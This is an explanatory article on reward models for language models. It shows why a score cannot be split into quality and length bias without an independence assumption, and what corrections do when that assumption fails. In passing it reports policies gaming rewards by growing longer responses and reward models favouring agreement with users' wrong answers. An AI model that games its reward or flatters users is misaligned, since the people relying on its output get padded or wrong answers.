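# Separating a learned reward into quality and bias: what can be identified, and what the independence assumption does

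## What is a reward model, and why split its score into quality and bias?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models train it on judgements of which of two responses people, or other AI systems, prefer. They then use it in place of a human judge because it can score very large numbers of texts cheaply. But the score often also varies with surface features of the text, most famously its length. Many correction methods therefore treat the score as the sum of two parts, one for quality and one for the surface feature, and try to remove the second.

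### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score well. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Reward models therefore matter most where it is hardest to distinguish quality from mere presentation.

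To collect the data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so a model of their choices has to allow for chance.

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Write q for the prompt, A and B for two responses to it, and r(q, A) for the score of the first. The formula is

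P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(q, A)) / [exp(r(q, A)) + exp(r(q, B))]

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.0) is about 2.72, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

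A single choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*. The size of the gap between two scores therefore comes from the formula and from how the network generalises over many comparisons.

### The constant that preferences leave open

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, mentions that developers use the finished score for RLHF training, for filtering training data, and for selecting responses at the time of use. The simplest form of selection is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

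Most of these uses compare responses to the same prompt, and so does the training. Adding a number f(q) that depends only on the prompt to every score for that prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probability, because that probability depends only on the difference r(q, A) − r(q, B). Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, 73 percent, as scores of 2 and 1, and another prompt could have an offset of −50 without changing the fit.

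The constant also drops out when a policy trains on the reward. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximises it:

π(y | q) = π_ref(y | q) · exp(r(q, y) / β) / Z(q)

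Here Z(q) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses y to the prompt q add up to one. Adding f(q) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(q) by exp(f(q) / β), so the policy doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the differences between scores for the same prompt are identifiable, but the overall level of those scores is not. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that more comparisons do not fix this. The InstructGPT developers set the level by shifting all scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. This applies the same shift to every prompt,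 so the offsets between prompts stay as training happened to set them.

These offsets matter when someone compares scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separately generated responses. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected set fell for all six reward models in the main comparison, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six were trained on pairwise preferences, including the one with the largest drop. Trained scores evidently carry some useful information about differences between prompts, even though the pairwise loss does nothing to ensure this. A bias estimate that pools scores from many prompts inherits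 these offsets, whether or not they are useful.

### Length as the standard example

Researchers have studied length more than any other characteristic. It is easy to measure, and early RLHF made responses visibly longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined this on three preference datasets, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. RLHF raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces) on WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to questions; from 203 to 257 on Stack, which takes its preferences from votes on a technical forum; and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, which consists of synthetic dialogue.

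The next experiment replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length, highest at a chosen target and lower on either side of it. Policies trained on length alone beat the starting model in 56, 59 and 64 percent of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for policies trained on the learned rewards.

This result is now dated, and it needs careful reading because the judges were language models, which may favour long answers. Length alone was also not enough. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight responses from the starting model, the win rates were 48, 57 and 52 percent, although on WebGPT and RLCD these responses were longer than those of the length-trained policies. They argue that the penalty for drifting from the starting model rules out padding and repetition, so a policy rewarded for length ends up writing more descriptively.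 They also allow that length may be legitimate to reward, since a longer answer can be more informative.

Measurements of the reward models give more direct evidence. *Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, from −1 through 0 (no such relation) to 1. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Yet the longer response was labelled as preferred in only 56, 60 and 63 percent of training pairs, respectively. Balancing the data so that long and short responses won equally often did not reliably fix the problem, and on RLCD the correlation fell only to 0.62. This is partly why correcting the finished score is attractive.

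### What current reward models do

Newer reward models show a different pattern. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they prepared an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordy rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often each correct version outscored the incorrect solution. If length did not affect the score, the wordy version would win as often as the shorter one.

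The table also gives two correlations between reward and length. The within-prompt figure is the average correlation across sets of 64 responses to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests. The pooled figure is a rank correlation over all the responses in RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Wordy correct answer wins | Within-prompt correlation | Pooled correlation |
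|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The older model shows the classic bias toward long answers, doing no better than chance until the correct answer becomes long. The four newer models have the opposite bias, which Fein and colleagues connect with training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. Fein and colleagues' standard is that wordiness alone should not push a correct answer below an incorrect one. The four newer models fail it, since each prefers the correct answer less often once it is wordy. The standard does not require complete neutrality about length, so a model could meet it and still give a 477-word answer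 to a school problem a lower score for being too long.

The within-prompt correlations are far below those of 2023, though the prompts and responses differ. The pooled correlations are larger than the within-prompt ones for every model, and for AllenAI-Llama-8B the two have opposite signs. The two columns come from different datasets, but the gap remains on the AlpacaEval responses alone, where the average size of the correlation is 0.32 pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

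*Confounding* can produce such a gap. It occurs when a third factor influences two quantities and so creates or hides an association between them. Here that factor can be the prompt, since a request for an essay calls for a longer response than a request for a date, and responses to the two prompts may also score differently for reasons unrelated to length. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar case among annotators, where quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences but some people are quick at everything. They therefore compare response times only within groups, such as the decisions of one annotator. Similarly, comparing only responses to the same prompt removes confounding by the prompt, but not by factors that vary between those responses, such as the amount of correct detail.

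Training still changes the length of a policy's responses, but the link between length and quality is less simple than it looked in 2023. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a base model's responses averaged 668 tokens on AlpacaEval. Training against a reward model lowered the average to 400 when the training prompts were mathematical and raised it to 729 when they came from chat. On Arena-Hard, which also uses open-ended prompts, statistically adjusting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change the models' ranking.

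Response length rose more steeply in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the reward depends on a checklist of criteria. It grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and longer responses satisfied more of the items that require something to be present. The paper reports this as a correlation and does not claim that length caused the higher scores. A response that covers more required points will usually be longer.

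### The additive equation

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, put the idea of a separate bias into the form that this subject mostly uses. Let x stand for a prompt and a response taken together. Then

r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x))

The left side, r(x), is the reward model's score. The characteristic c(x) is a number computed from the text. Huang and colleagues mainly use the text's length in characters, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the markers for bold type. The bias term b converts that number into reward that the response has not earned. The remainder, r*(x), is the content component. Only r(x) and c(x) are observable.

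Writing the equation this way assumes that b depends only on c(x), so a 2,000-character response receives the same bonus whether it is excellent or poor, and whether the prompt asks for a proof or a poem. The bonus need not grow steadily with length. It could rise at first and then level off or fall.

Only the difference between the two bias terms affects a comparison. In the earlier example, where A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, suppose A is much longer. If the extra length adds 0.4 points to A's score, A still leads by 0.6 after the correction, and the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred drops from 73 to 65 percent. If it adds 1.5 points, B leads by 0.5. The observed scores are the same in both cases, so whether the corrected ranking is right depends on how accurately b can be estimated.

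Here r* is the model's score minus one named bias, so it still contains every other error the model makes. This differs from the Bradley-Terry literature, where the star usually marks the true reward behind people's choices. The five models that Fein and colleagues tested had many such errors. Putting an expression of uncertainty before a correct answer cut the rate at which it beat an incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On questions where the models otherwise gave the right answer the top score, they favoured agreement with a user who suggested a wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Subtracting a perfectly estimated length term would not remove either fault. Any prompt-specific constant also remains in r*.

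Preference data may not settle whether b should be called bias. Lamparth and colleagues observe that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable in such data from one that matters to quality. The split also cannot be identified from scores alone, and most corrections add the assumption that quality and the characteristic are unrelated.

"Unrelated" can mean several things. Two quantities are *independent* if knowing one gives no information about the other. *Mean independence* is weaker: the average of r* must be the same at every value of c, but its spread may differ. Zero correlation is weaker still. If quality rises with length up to 300 words and falls symmetrically beyond that, the correlation between them can be zero over responses whose lengths are balanced around 300 words, even though length still predicts quality quite well.

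## Why can the split not be read off the scores, and what does independence add?

In the additive equation r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x)), the learned reward r is known, but the quality r* and the bias b are not. Any term that depends only on the characteristic c(x) can be assigned to either unknown function. The proof is short and shows how much a further assumption must determine.

### The ambiguity

Take any function h of the characteristic. Add it to the content component and subtract it from the bias term:

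r*′(x) = r*(x) + h(c(x))

b′(c) = b(c) − h(c)

The two copies of h cancel in the sum, so r*′(x) + b′(c(x)) still equals r(x) for every text, and b′ still depends only on the characteristic, as the additive equation requires. If h is constant, it shifts every corrected score equally and leaves comparisons between texts unchanged. Any other h raises the corrected scores of some texts relative to others.

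Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one prompt, two of 100 words and two of 300. The last three columns give the content component r* for three possible sizes of the length bonus.

| Response | Words | Score | r* with no bonus | r* with a bonus of 0.5 per 100 words | r* with a bonus of 1 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First short | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Second short | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
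| First long | 300 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Second long | 300 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Each move one column to the right applies h(c) = −0.5 per 100 words. All three columns fit the scores perfectly, but the best response differs between them. The second long response beats the second short one by a point if there is no bonus, ties with it if the bonus is 0.5, and loses by a point if the bonus is 1.

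The two short responses are one point apart in every column, and so are the two long ones, because h takes the same value for texts of the same length. Given additivity, the scores therefore determine differences in r* between texts with the same value of c. When two texts have different values of c, either can have the higher r*, depending on the choice of h.

### Why more data does not help

According to *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in econometrics, a parameter is identifiable only if different values of it imply different distributions of the observable data. The original split and the one altered by h imply the same distribution of scores and lengths, so these data cannot distinguish them. Scoring another million texts would show more precisely how the score varies with length, but every choice of h would still fit the data equally well.

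*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Its statistical model gives each answer i a quality θᵢ and adds a bonus k·xᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if the answer includes wordy elaboration that adds no content and 0 if it is terse. Raising the quality of every elaborated answer by some amount δ and lowering k by the same δ leaves the predicted probability of every verdict unchanged. The verdicts alone therefore cannot separate quality from bias, even when the bias towards elaboration is a single unknown number.

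To measure this, Xu and colleagues set k to a range of values, refitted everything else each time, and compared how well the model fitted. In all 48 sets of verdicts from four judges, changing k left the fit the same to four decimal places, whether the set held 240 comparisons or 6,320.

The preference for the first position can be identified from the same data because the judges saw each pair in both orders, so the position changed while the answers stayed the same. Writing the same content at two lengths would provide the equivalent variation in length. Without it, the comparisons determine only each answer's apparent quality, θᵢ + k·xᵢ, which corresponds to a reward model's score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying mathematics is old. The same problem arises whenever a statistical model gives each unit its own free effect and also includes a fixed property of that unit.

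### The same problem in models with interactions

The content component r* is a function of the whole text, and a text's length is one of its properties. Nothing in the additive equation therefore stops r* from containing a function of length. Additive models with interactions have the same structure. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, study models of the form

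Y ≈ f₀ + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₁, X₂)

The functions f₁ and f₂ are the main effects of the two variables, and f₃ is their interaction. Because f₃ may contain a function of X₁ alone, part of f₁ can move into it without changing any prediction. One of the paper's examples amounts to the function X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂. In this form each variable has a main effect, but the function also equals (X₁ + 1)(X₂ + 1) − 1, which has only an interaction and a constant.

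Functional ANOVA, a method for splitting a function into such terms, chooses one version by requiring that an interaction contain only what no function of fewer variables can account for. If the interaction is a table of values, the average of each row and each column must be zero, with each cell weighted by how often that combination occurs. Lengerich and colleagues' *purification* algorithm subtracts each row's average from the table and adds it to the matching main effect. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero.

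Purification never changes a model's predictions, but it can change how people interpret the model. In a model of Californian house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification, but not after.

The answer also depends on the weights. Suppose a score is 1 if a response is both correct and long, and 0 otherwise, and that correctness and length are unrelated in the data. If half the responses are correct, long responses average 0.5 and short ones 0, so the main effect of being long rather than short is 0.5. If 90 percent are correct, the same scoring rule gives a main effect of 0.9.

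When Lengerich and colleagues imitated COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weighting. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) describes an unweighted decomposition, which treats all combinations as equally common, and one that uses the observed frequencies. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the observed frequencies and notes that the decomposition depends on this choice.

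*Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler case, the function x₁ + x₂. If x₁ averages zero in one population and μ in another, its component is x₁ in the first and x₁ − μ in the second. An analyst comparing the components could conclude that x₁ has a different effect in the two populations, when only its average differs. These components differ by a constant, which would cancel in a comparison of two responses, but the change from 0.5 to 0.9 in the earlier example would not.

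Functional ANOVA doesn't require independent inputs. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) obtains a unique decomposition for dependent inputs, provided that their joint density stays above some positive minimum over their whole range. Roughly, this means that every combination of input values has to occur, which is a form of overlap. But the method also requires data on every input, and a set of scored responses has a column for length but not for quality.

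### What mean independence adds

Mean independence fills this gap with an assumption. Write E[ · | c(x) = t] for the average over texts whose characteristic equals t, and m for the constant average of the content component:

E[r*(x) | c(x) = t] = m for every t

Now average both sides of the additive equation over the texts with c(x) = t. They all have the same bias term, b(t), so

E[r(x) | c(x) = t] = m + b(t)

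The left side is the average score of texts of that length, which can be observed. Subtracting the averages at two lengths cancels the unknown m and leaves b(t₁) − b(t₂), which is all that a comparison needs.

Mean independence leaves only one split, apart from constants. If r* + h(c) also had the same average at every length, then m + h(t) would not vary with t, so h must be constant. In the table of four responses, the average score is 1.5 at 100 words and 2.5 at 300. Under mean independence, the bonus must be 0.5 per 100 words, because the content component then averages 1.0 at both lengths. With no bonus those averages would be 1.5 and 2.5, and with a bonus of 1 per 100 words they would be 0.5 and −0.5.

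This is the rule of functional ANOVA applied to two terms. The term that depends on the whole text must contain nothing that a function of length could explain. In functional ANOVA the rule is a convention for describing a function, and another would describe the same function equally well. In a reward correction the calculation is the same, but the rule is a claim that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. If the claim is false, the correction removes some real quality along with the bias.

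### The three assumptions of Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues make three assumptions on top of additivity. They call the first one independence. For two responses to the same prompt, with lengths c₁ and c₂, the expected difference in the content component is zero, whatever the lengths:

E[r*(x₁) − r*(x₂) | c(x₁) = c₁, c(x₂) = c₂] = 0

Despite its name, this assumption concerns only averages, so it is a form of mean independence. The second assumption, sufficient density, is that the observed values of the characteristic lie close together across its range. The third, Lipschitz continuity, is that the bias term changes slowly, meaning that for some number K, the bias terms at two lengths differ by at most K times the difference between the lengths.

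Given additivity, the first assumption identifies the bias term at the lengths that occur in the data. Density and continuity alone would not identify it, because subtracting a slowly changing h from a slowly changing b gives another slowly changing bias term. They matter when the sample is finite. Few responses will have exactly 1,834 characters, so Huang and colleagues estimate the average score at that length from responses of similar length. Density means there are enough of these responses, and continuity limits the error from using them.

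For example, suppose K is 0.001 points per character and the neighbourhood extends 100 characters in each direction. Each neighbour's bias term is then within 0.1 points of the one at the target length, and so is their average. A comparison of two responses uses two of these averages, so the error from this source is at most 0.2 points. A larger dataset allows a narrower neighbourhood, which shrinks this error towards zero, but it does not reduce the error from a false independence assumption.

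### Full independence, mean independence and zero correlation

Full independence implies mean independence, which implies zero correlation, but neither implication works in reverse.

Suppose every short answer has quality 0, while half of the long answers have quality 1 and half have −1. Average quality is 0 at both lengths, so mean independence holds and the bias term is identifiable. Full independence fails because quality varies among long answers but not among short ones. Mean independence is not symmetric, because length does not predict average quality here but quality predicts length perfectly. Answers with quality 0 are all short, and the rest are all long. The correction requires only that average quality be the same at every length, so it works even though average length varies with quality.

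Zero correlation is enough only if the shape of the bias is known in advance. Say the bias term is a straight line, b(c) = s·c. Then

Cov(r, c) = Cov(r*, c) + s·Var(c) = s·Var(c)

and the slope s equals Cov(r, c) / Var(c), the slope of an ordinary regression line. If the bias term may bend, some ambiguity returns, because any h that is itself uncorrelated with length can still move between the two terms. A hump centred on a balanced range of lengths is one such function.

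The method that Xu and colleagues examine relies on an assumption very close to zero correlation. To choose a value of k when the comparisons cannot, it uses priors, which are distributions describing the values considered plausible before any data arrive. The prior on quality has no connection with elaboration. Writing φ for apparent quality, N for the number of answers, and λ and 1/τ² for the strengths of the priors on quality and on the bonus, Xu and colleagues derive the estimate

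k̂ = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, N is 30, λ is 1 and 1/τ² is 0.1. About half the answers are elaborated, so Var(x) is about 0.25. The denominator is then 7.6, compared with 7.5 without the prior on the bonus, so k̂ is the regression slope reduced by about 1 percent. The prior treats any part of apparent quality that varies with elaboration as bias. That was reasonable in these experiments because elaboration was assigned almost independently of quality. Estimating the strength of the prior from the data would not remove the assumption, because every strength corresponds to a split that the comparisons cannot distinguish from the others.

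### Pooled and within-prompt versions

Huang and colleagues state their independence assumption for two responses to the same prompt, but they estimate the bias from average scores pooled over all prompts. Their assumption justifies averaging the score differences between responses to the same prompt. The pooled estimate is right only under a different assumption, that r* has the same average at every length across the whole dataset.

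Neither form implies the other. The table shows the content component for responses to two prompts, with the same number of responses in each cell. In both rows the true bias is zero, so the scores equal r*.

| | Prompt 1, 100 words | Prompt 1, 300 words | Prompt 2, 300 words | Prompt 2, 500 words | Pooled averages at 100, 300 and 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the within-prompt form holds | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
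| Only the pooled form holds | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the first row, prompt 1 might ask for a fact and prompt 2 for an essay. Length doesn't affect response quality for either prompt. But the pooled averages rise by a point for every 200 words, so a pooled correction would take a point off the longer response to each prompt.

In the second row, the longer response is better by one point for both prompts. Prompt 2 gets longer responses but has a lower general level, which exactly cancels this advantage in the pooled averages. A pooled estimate correctly finds no bias, whereas a within-prompt estimate would treat the real one-point advantage as bias and remove it.

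Another problem with the pooled form is that it depends on the offsets between prompts, which pairwise preference training leaves undetermined. If training had lowered every score for prompt 2 by two points, the reward model in the first row would predict the same preferences, but the pooled form would hold. Whether the assumption is true can therefore depend on offsets that training set by chance. The within-prompt form avoids this problem because the offsets cancel.

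Huang and colleagues' version is still an average over prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for detail and half for brevity, and a longer response gains a point on the first kind and loses a point on the second. The average difference is zero, so the full set identifies the bias term, but an estimate from the brevity prompts alone would be wrong. In slides for a 2025 conference talk on their method, they accept that independence may fail for a specific subset of instructions, and their paper mentions prompts that all request concise answers.

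### Why the scores cannot test the assumption

Subtracting the average score at each length leaves a remainder that averages zero at every length, whatever the data. Checking whether the average remainder still varies with length therefore cannot test whether quality is mean-independent of length. Any set of scores and lengths is compatible with mean independence and, by the ambiguity proof, equally compatible with average quality that rises, falls or fluctuates with length. Huang and colleagues count a weak correlation between corrected rewards and length as a sign of a good correction. A weak correlation confirms that the subtraction removed the association, but it would be just as weak if much of that association had been real quality.

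Under additivity, the scores can show that full independence is false. If r* has the same distribution at every length, the scores at each length must have the same spread around their average. If the scores of short answers span one point and those of long answers span three, then additivity and full independence can't both be true. Equal spread proves little, though, because it would also occur if quality rose by a point per 100 words with the same scatter at every length, which would violate independence.

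Scoring a second dataset with the same reward model is another partial check. If additivity and mean independence hold in both datasets, the two estimated bias curves should differ only by a constant. If their shapes differ, at least one assumption fails in at least one dataset. If their shapes match, mean independence could still fail, because quality might rise with length in the same way in both datasets.

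A direct test of the independence assumption requires information about quality that does not come from the scores. The benchmark RewardBench provides this by labeling the better response in each pair. Huang and colleagues report that the shorter response is labeled better in 60 percent of pairs, and conclude that the ideal correlation between reward and length on this benchmark is slightly negative. Xu and colleagues propose checking whether a correction improves agreement with a small number of trusted comparisons. This tests a consequence of the assumption and also requires outside labels.

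### Effect and unwarranted effect

The *effect* of length on a score is the change in the score when a text gets longer while its content stays the same. Even someone who knew this effect exactly would need a standard of quality to find the bias term, which is the unwarranted part of that change.

The same scores are consistent with different amounts of bias. Suppose adding 100 words with no new content raises the score by 0.3 points. If length does not affect quality, the bias is the full 0.3. If readers value brevity and the longer version is worse by 0.2, the bias is 0.5, because the score should have fallen by 0.2. If the extra words make the text easier to follow and this improves quality by 0.3, there is no bias to correct.

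Published definitions of bias make this judgement at different points. *Penalizing Length* (2025), which studies automatic metrics for translation quality, defines length bias as the average predicted quality at a given length minus the true quality. The true quality comes from human assessments under written guidelines, so the standard is explicit. In the notation used here, the definition corresponds to

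b(t) = E[r(x) | c(x) = t] − E[r*(x) | c(x) = t]

Under the additive equation, specifying a bias curve also specifies how average quality varies with length, even without assuming independence. Mean independence adds the assumption that average quality is the same at every length.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) instead counts a judge as biased if its scores change systematically when an edit preserves a response's factual content and logical structure. This definition doesn't require measuring quality, but the choice of edits assumes what quality is. One edit adds a few explanatory or transitional phrases, which a teacher might reasonably think make the response clearer. Another inserts a plausible academic-style citation, which a fact-checker might mark down if it turned out not to exist. A judge that systematically rewarded the added phrases or penalized the nonexistent citations would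 be biased under this definition. Fein and colleagues avoid most such disputes by using mathematics problems, where correctness is the standard.

A model's preference for longer answers can be strongest on one set of pairs and unwarranted on another. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human judgements. On the natural pairs, the model chose the longer answer 55 percent of the time, and the longer answer was the better one according to the human labels 56 percent of the time. On one group of pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive, the figures were 40 and 13 percent. The model chose the longer answer less often in this group, but only here did its rate differ much from the human one.

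The human standard may itself contain biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider how to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a *planner*, which turns goals into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces the observed actions. Observing the person for longer doesn't help, because this is true even when their behaviour is completely known.

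Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is usually not the right one. A person who perfectly maximises a reward for doing whatever they actually do is simpler to describe than one with realistic goals and biases. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the realistic explanation gives another that is about as simple but has the opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a person's goals from their behaviour requires normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot provide.

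The ambiguity in a reward model's score is milder, since only functions of the characteristic can move between the quality and bias terms. If the characteristic is length, the ambiguity doesn't affect comparisons between responses of equal length. But choosing the simplest bias term doesn't resolve it here either, because that term is b = 0, which leaves every score unchanged. The scores don't determine which standard of quality to use, so people have to choose one. Once they have, mean independence is a factual claim that they can check against labels made to that standard.

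## What does the correction do when quality and the characteristic are related?

Mean independence requires responses of every length to be equally good on average. Suppose instead that average quality varies with length, and write m(t) for the average of r* over texts whose characteristic equals t. In the previous section m was constant, but here it can be any function. The correction still subtracts the average score at each length.

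### What the subtraction removes

Averaging both sides of the additive equation over the texts with c(x) = t gives

E[r(x) | c(x) = t] = m(t) + b(t)

Subtracting this average from the score of a text with that length leaves

r(x) − m(c(x)) − b(c(x)) = r*(x) − m(c(x))

The correction removes the bias term, whatever its size or shape, but it also removes the average quality of texts at each length. The corrected score therefore measures how much better a text is than the average text of the same length. If long answers are more useful on average, their corrected scores don't reflect that advantage.

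For two texts A and B, the uncorrected margin is wrong by b(c_A) − b(c_B), and the corrected margin is wrong by −[m(c_A) − m(c_B)]. If average quality m is 1.0 at 100 words, 1.6 at 300 and 1.4 at 600, the corrected margin of a 300-word text over a 100-word text is 0.6 points too low, and that of a 600-word text over a 300-word text is 0.2 points too high.

### The straight-line case

The size of the two errors is easiest to compare when quality and bias both change with length along straight lines. Let c be the length in hundreds of words, and let

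r*(x) = αc + u and b(c) = βc

Here α is the quality that comes with each extra 100 words, β is the unearned reward for those words, and u is the remaining quality, which has the same average at every length. Practical methods often assume a linear bias. For example, *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) models the length component of a reward as a coefficient times the length.

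The score is then (α + β)c + u, and a regression of scores on length has slope α + β. The scores identify this sum, but not how much of it comes from quality and how much from bias. Let Δc and Δu denote the differences in c and u between A and B.

| | Margin of A over B | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Content component | αΔc + Δu | none |
| Uncorrected score | (α + β)Δc + Δu | βΔc |
| Corrected score | Δu | −αΔc |

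The correction brings the margin closer to the truth only if |α| is smaller than |β|.

This rule is about the size of margins. The correction can make margins more accurate and still rank more pairs wrongly. Suppose the texts in each pair differ in length by 100 words, α = 0.4, β = 0.5, and Δu follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correction reduces the error in each margin from 0.5 to 0.4 points, but it ranks 29 percent of the pairs wrongly, compared with 18 percent for the uncorrected scores. The corrected ranking is wrong when the longer text's u is lower by up to 0.4, and the uncorrected ranking is wrong when it is lower by 0.4 to 0.9. Differences in the first range are more common because they lie nearer the centre of the curve.

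### Two cases with the same scores

Suppose answer A is 300 words long (c = 3, u = 0), and answer B is 100 words long but better than its length would suggest (c = 1, u = 0.5). The table compares two ways of dividing the same slope of 0.6.

| | A | B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in both cases | 1.8 | 1.1 | A by 0.7 |
| Fully corrected score in both cases | 0.0 | 0.5 | B by 0.5 |
| Content component if α = 0.4 and β = 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | A by 0.3 |
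| Content component if α = 0.1 and β = 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | B by 0.3 |

The scores alone cannot distinguish these two cases. In the first, most of the slope is real quality, so the uncorrected score ranks the answers correctly and full correction reverses the ranking. In the second, most of the slope is bias, so full correction fixes the ranking, although it exaggerates B's lead.

In this pair, A is 200 words longer and B leads by 0.5 in u, so A is better exactly when 100 extra words are worth more than 0.25 points of quality (α > 0.25). If we know only that α lies between 0.3 and 0.5, we can still rank A above B. If the plausible range includes 0.25, the pair remains undecided. Each pair has its own threshold, so a rough range for α can settle many comparisons without an exact split.

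### Partial correction

An obvious compromise is to subtract only a fraction γ of the fitted line. The corrected score is then (1 − γ)(α + β)c + u, which equals the content component if (1 − γ)(α + β) = α. Solving for γ gives

γ = β / (α + β)

The ideal fraction is the share of the slope that is bias. In the first case it is 0.2/0.6, or one third. Removing that share of the slope takes 0.6 points from A and 0.2 from B, which leaves their true values of 1.2 and 0.9. In the second case the fraction is five sixths, which leaves 0.3 and 0.6. Scores and lengths alone can't determine the fraction, because they show the total slope but not how much of it is bias.

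The ideal fraction γ can be greater than 1 or less than 0. If quality falls by 0.2 points per 100 words while the bias adds 0.6, the observed slope is 0.4, and the correction has to remove 1.5 times that slope. If quality rises by 0.6 and the model wrongly deducts 0.2, the observed slope is again 0.4, but γ is −0.5, so the right correction would increase the reward for length.

Huang and colleagues include such a fraction in their method, called the calibration constant γ, so that users can adjust the correction to what they know about quality and length. The best average gain on RewardBench came at γ = 1.4. Under the straight-line model, this means the bias was about 1.4 times the observed slope and quality fell with length by about 0.4 times that slope. The direction agrees with the benchmark's labels, which more often favour the shorter response. But Huang and colleagues needed those labels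 to find the value, and a dataset in which longer answers are better would require a different value.

A fixed penalty per word has a similar problem, because choosing it amounts to guessing the bias. Subtracting k points per 100 words reduces the error in the margins only if k is between 0 and 2β, and it is exactly right only if k = β.

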